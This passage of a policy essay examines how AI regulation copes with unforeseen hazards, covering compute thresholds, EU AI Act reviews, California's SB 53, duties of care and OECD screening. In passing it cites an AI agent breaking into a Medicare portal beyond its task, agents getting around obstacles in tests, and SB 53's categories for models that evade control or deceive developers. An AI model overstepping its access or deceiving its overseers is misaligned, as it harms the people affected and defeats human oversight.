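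Reviewers cannot correct for this by assuming that every technology will arrive early. Roco expected the most advanced nanotechnology too soon, and the Venter Institute's team expected a flood of algae that never came. But the AI record shows that limiting a review to "near-term" capabilities is risky. If reviewers in August 2025 had relied on Todd's forecast and put off anything that needed near-perfect mathematics until 2030, their review would have been out of date in about 13 months.

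### Forecasts of harm

Survey respondents also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. They put the chance of a rise from low to medium at 60 per cent for cybersecurity and 65 per cent for autonomy, and the chance of a rise from medium to high at only 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. A single event cannot refute a 30 per cent forecast, but many of the forecasters had doubted that models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons, and according to Epoch AI they were wrong. Nobody could score a fourth question, about persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category.

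A danger rating still describes only what a model can do, and whether harm follows also depends on who uses the model, how well others defend themselves, and luck. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. A prediction of mass unemployment based on the test scores would so far have been wrong.

A gap analysis needs a conditional forecast, such as how much damage agents would do if they could break into most websites. AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score because the condition is often never met.

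Reviewers can therefore find a gap without a forecast, but they need at least a rough forecast to decide which gap matters most. Available forecasts predict test scores better than they predict harm, and a lawyer could not infer from a score of 82 per cent on Cybench that an agent might break into a server while looking for medical statistics. Legislators have tried several ways of writing law that depends less on such forecasts.

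### Thresholds of computing power

Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must then meet the stricter duties for models with systemic risk, unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not pose such a risk.

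As a rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the European threshold but below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The threshold is based on the assumption that more training makes a model more dangerous. Legislators don't have to know what the danger will be, and developers can tell before training whether the duties will apply. A threshold can therefore cover a capability that nobody has named, if it comes from a larger training run.

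A training-compute threshold fails if models improve without using more training compute. The Institute for Law & AI warned in its 2025 comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that numerical thresholds are "particularly at risk of becoming obsolete". One reason is better algorithms. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train in 2026 would have an equally capable successor in 2029 that took 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the European threshold. Another reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, adds that newer models do much of their computing while answering questions, which a training threshold does not count.

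A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Maldonado cites a projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. New York's law at first addressed a known fault in such thresholds by covering distilled models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026 to match California's wording.

Maldonado would prefer a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which a federal centre would keep up to date. This would replace a poor proxy, but testers would have to know which capabilities to look for, so an unnamed capability could again fall outside the definition. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by defining high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. That approach needs no list of capabilities, but a model can fall behind the most advanced ones and still be dangerous.

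### Powers to amend and scheduled reviews

The European Commission must amend its computing threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after algorithms improve. It does so by delegated act, a rule it adopts itself but Parliament or the Council can block. It can also designate an individual model as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the provision). These powers save years of legislating, but they depend on somebody noticing a dangerous model below the threshold.

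Officials have less freedom with the Act's lists. The Commission can add a high-risk use only if it falls within one of the eight areas already listed and is at least as risky as the uses listed there. A general office agent may fit none of those areas. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must consider whether to add new areas, first by 2 August 2028 and then every four years. AI scores on FrontierMath rose from 2 per cent to 94 per cent in less than two years, which is under half the time between those reviews.

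The European Commission also has to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year. It published the first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May 2026. Officials want "a demonstrable and comparable risk" before they add a high-risk use, and they looked for evidence in databases of past AI incidents. The Act also lets them consider potential harm, but such a risk will be hard to demonstrate for a use that has not yet hurt anyone.

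The evidence was also almost a year old when the review came out. Officials had asked national governments in May and June 2025, and most of those present saw no need to change either list. One government suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware that could, for instance, compromise databases. The European Commission thought other laws already covered this and flagged it for monitoring. An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal a month after publication, but a similar ban in Australia would probably not have applied, because nobody intended the agent for that purpose.

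Legislators then changed the list of bans by another route. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted that July, banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators gave the "widespread use" of such tools as a reason, so the ban came after the harm had begun.

The ban covers systems intended to make such images, and also systems for which this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. It could therefore apply to a video generator that works in a way nobody has yet invented, although legislators had to know about the harm before they could write the ban.

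### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 combines a computing threshold with regular reporting and a yearly update (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. They choose the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally. The law in effect leaves the forecasting to the companies that know most about the next model. It relies on them to look for risks thoroughly and report them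 honestly, though it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The weakness is in the definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, but only if the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
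- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The comparison with a human criminal avoids the problem that Australian prosecutors would face, since nobody has to show that the software had a guilty mind. But the law covers only the kinds of risk it lists. Suppose a city lets a model control the chlorine in its drinking water under engineers' supervision, and the model makes a mistake that injures 60 people. The law would not count this as a catastrophic risk, because the model has not helped with a weapon, committed anything like a listed crime or evaded control.

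Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control. The fourth can give warning before harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On the published facts, the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, because it injured nobody and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. Australia's proposed reporting duty could be broader, because it would include agents that misbehave with no attacker involved.

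From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, so the yearly process can correct an outdated threshold without requiring anyone to look for hazards the law leaves out. The department can only advise, as an analysis for the California Assembly notes, and legislators have to pass any change.

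According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, officials will consider only public comments submitted before 1 June 2026 for the first report. Suppose a new kind of model appeared that July and officials covered it in their next report, due in January 2028. If legislators then passed a bill in September, as they did with SB 53 in 2025, it would normally take effect in January 2029, two and a half years after the model appeared. Legislators can act sooner, but they would have to do so without the help of the yearly process.

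### Laws that wait for a trigger

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Martin Skladany argues that legislators should pass contingent laws now so that they don't have to guess how AI will develop. One set of rules would take effect if AI destroyed jobs and another if it created them. Safety duties could also become stricter as models passed certain benchmarks.

Such a law can work even when the legislators' forecast is badly wrong. If legislators in August 2025 had attached a safety duty to a score of 90 per cent on FrontierMath, expecting it to matter around 2030, the duty would have taken effect by September 2026. Their error about the date would not have mattered, because the score would have triggered the duty.

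But they would still have had to choose a measure that tracks the danger, and a company could avoid the trigger by not publishing its scores. Skladany hopes legislators could provide for each possible future harm, but this would face the same difficulty as listing every fact that a body of law takes for granted. Broad outcomes, such as unemployment, are easier to list than capabilities, but a law triggered by an outcome takes effect only once the harm has begun.

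### General duties of care

The oldest of these devices is a general duty to take care. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer. Lord Atkin held that people must take reasonable care to avoid "acts or omissions which you can reasonably foresee would be likely to injure" others who are closely affected. The rule is not limited to particular products, and courts have since applied it to technologies that did not exist in 1932.

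The American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A person who skips a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss. If monitoring an agent costs $2 million and a break-in would cost $50 million, the developer should pay for monitoring when the chance of a break-in without it is above 4 per cent.

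Nobody can supply P for a capability that nobody has named. A court will ask afterwards whether a reasonable developer should have foreseen that kind of harm. The duty therefore still depends on a forecast, but the company must make it and a judge assesses it with hindsight. This division of labour is sensible because the company knows its model better than a legislator does.

The first victims of a new kind of harm may lose their case if nobody could have foreseen it, although their case makes similar harm foreseeable in later ones. A company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and damage to an election may leave no individual with a claim. General duties are also of little use when scientific evidence is lacking, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive conceded about nanomaterials in 2006.

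California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's introductory findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but they did not make this one of the law's duties. The European ban on sexual images uses similar language in a binding rule, though for only one kind of harm.

### Screening materials repeatedly

Regulators of new materials have tried a different approach. The OECD's *Early Awareness and Action System for advanced materials (Early4AdMa)* (2023) adapts a method developed by Dutch and German government institutes. Experts keep looking for new materials and check each one they select, rather than reviewing the law once.

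The system has seven steps in two tiers. In the optional first tier, experts scan scientific papers, patents, industry networks and conferences, then score each selected material from 1 to 5 on each of novelty, exposure, severity, scope and immediacy. A total of 5 to 9 is green, 10 to 15 yellow and 16 to 25 red. The experts also do an initial check of the material's sustainability and whether existing law covers it. Under the guidance, inadequate legal coverage is a clear need for action whatever the score.

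In the second tier, experts gather more information and answer detailed questions about health, the environment, the law and sustainability. They can answer "unknown", with an explanation, which is an improvement on the "None" that European reviewers entered for active materials in 2016. The experts then propose research or regulatory action and later monitor the results.

The OECD system differs most from the European Commission's review of AI in its standard of evidence. An indication of a problem is enough under the OECD system because it commits a government only to further work, not to a ban.

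Even this system gives slightly more weight to imminent hazards. Suppose a material scores 4 for novelty, 2 for exposure, 5 for severity and 3 for scope. If its hazard is many years away, it scores 1 for immediacy, for a total of 15, which is yellow. If the hazard is imminent, it scores 5, for a total of 19, which is red. The OECD also concedes that the system may work better for materials in the later stages of development, and that its detailed questions come from more than a decade of research on small particles. A hazard unlike those studied in that research would be easier to miss. The advice on scanning is only a suggestion, and the method has no legal force.

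### Whether the bias goes away

One way to compare these devices is to imagine officials at the start of 2026, when agents had got around obstacles in laboratory tests but the Medicare portal was still secure. The table assumes that each device was fully in force where the agent's developer worked.

| Device | Response to the laboratory evidence |
|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | The developer must assess risks from its most capable models, though lawyers dispute whether this includes unreleased ones |
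| Yearly review of the EU's lists | Probably none, because officials look for demonstrable risk and agents may fit none of the eight areas |
| SB 53's summaries on internal use | The developer reports any assessment of catastrophic risk, but an ordinary break-in is too small to count |
| SB 53's incident reports | None, unless a model deceived its developer outside a test |
| General duty of care | None until a victim sues, but the tests would help show that the break-in was foreseeable |
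| Repeated screening, as for materials | Experts examine the behaviour and the law, but nobody has to act on their advice |

The lists and most incident reports begin with harm that has already happened, so they shorten the delay but leave the bias in place. The computing threshold, the internal summaries and repeated screening can start before harm occurs, which reduces the bias, although somebody still has to imagine what to look for. Gardhouse and colleagues add that occasional oversight does not give regulators the tools to supervise agents or intervene. More frequent reviews would not solve that, because an agent can do damage between reviews.

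The benefit of a shorter delay depends on the hazard. In the earlier example of damage spread over ten years, acting a year sooner saved $100 million. If a mirror bacterium could not be contained after release, even an incident report filed within 24 hours would come too late.
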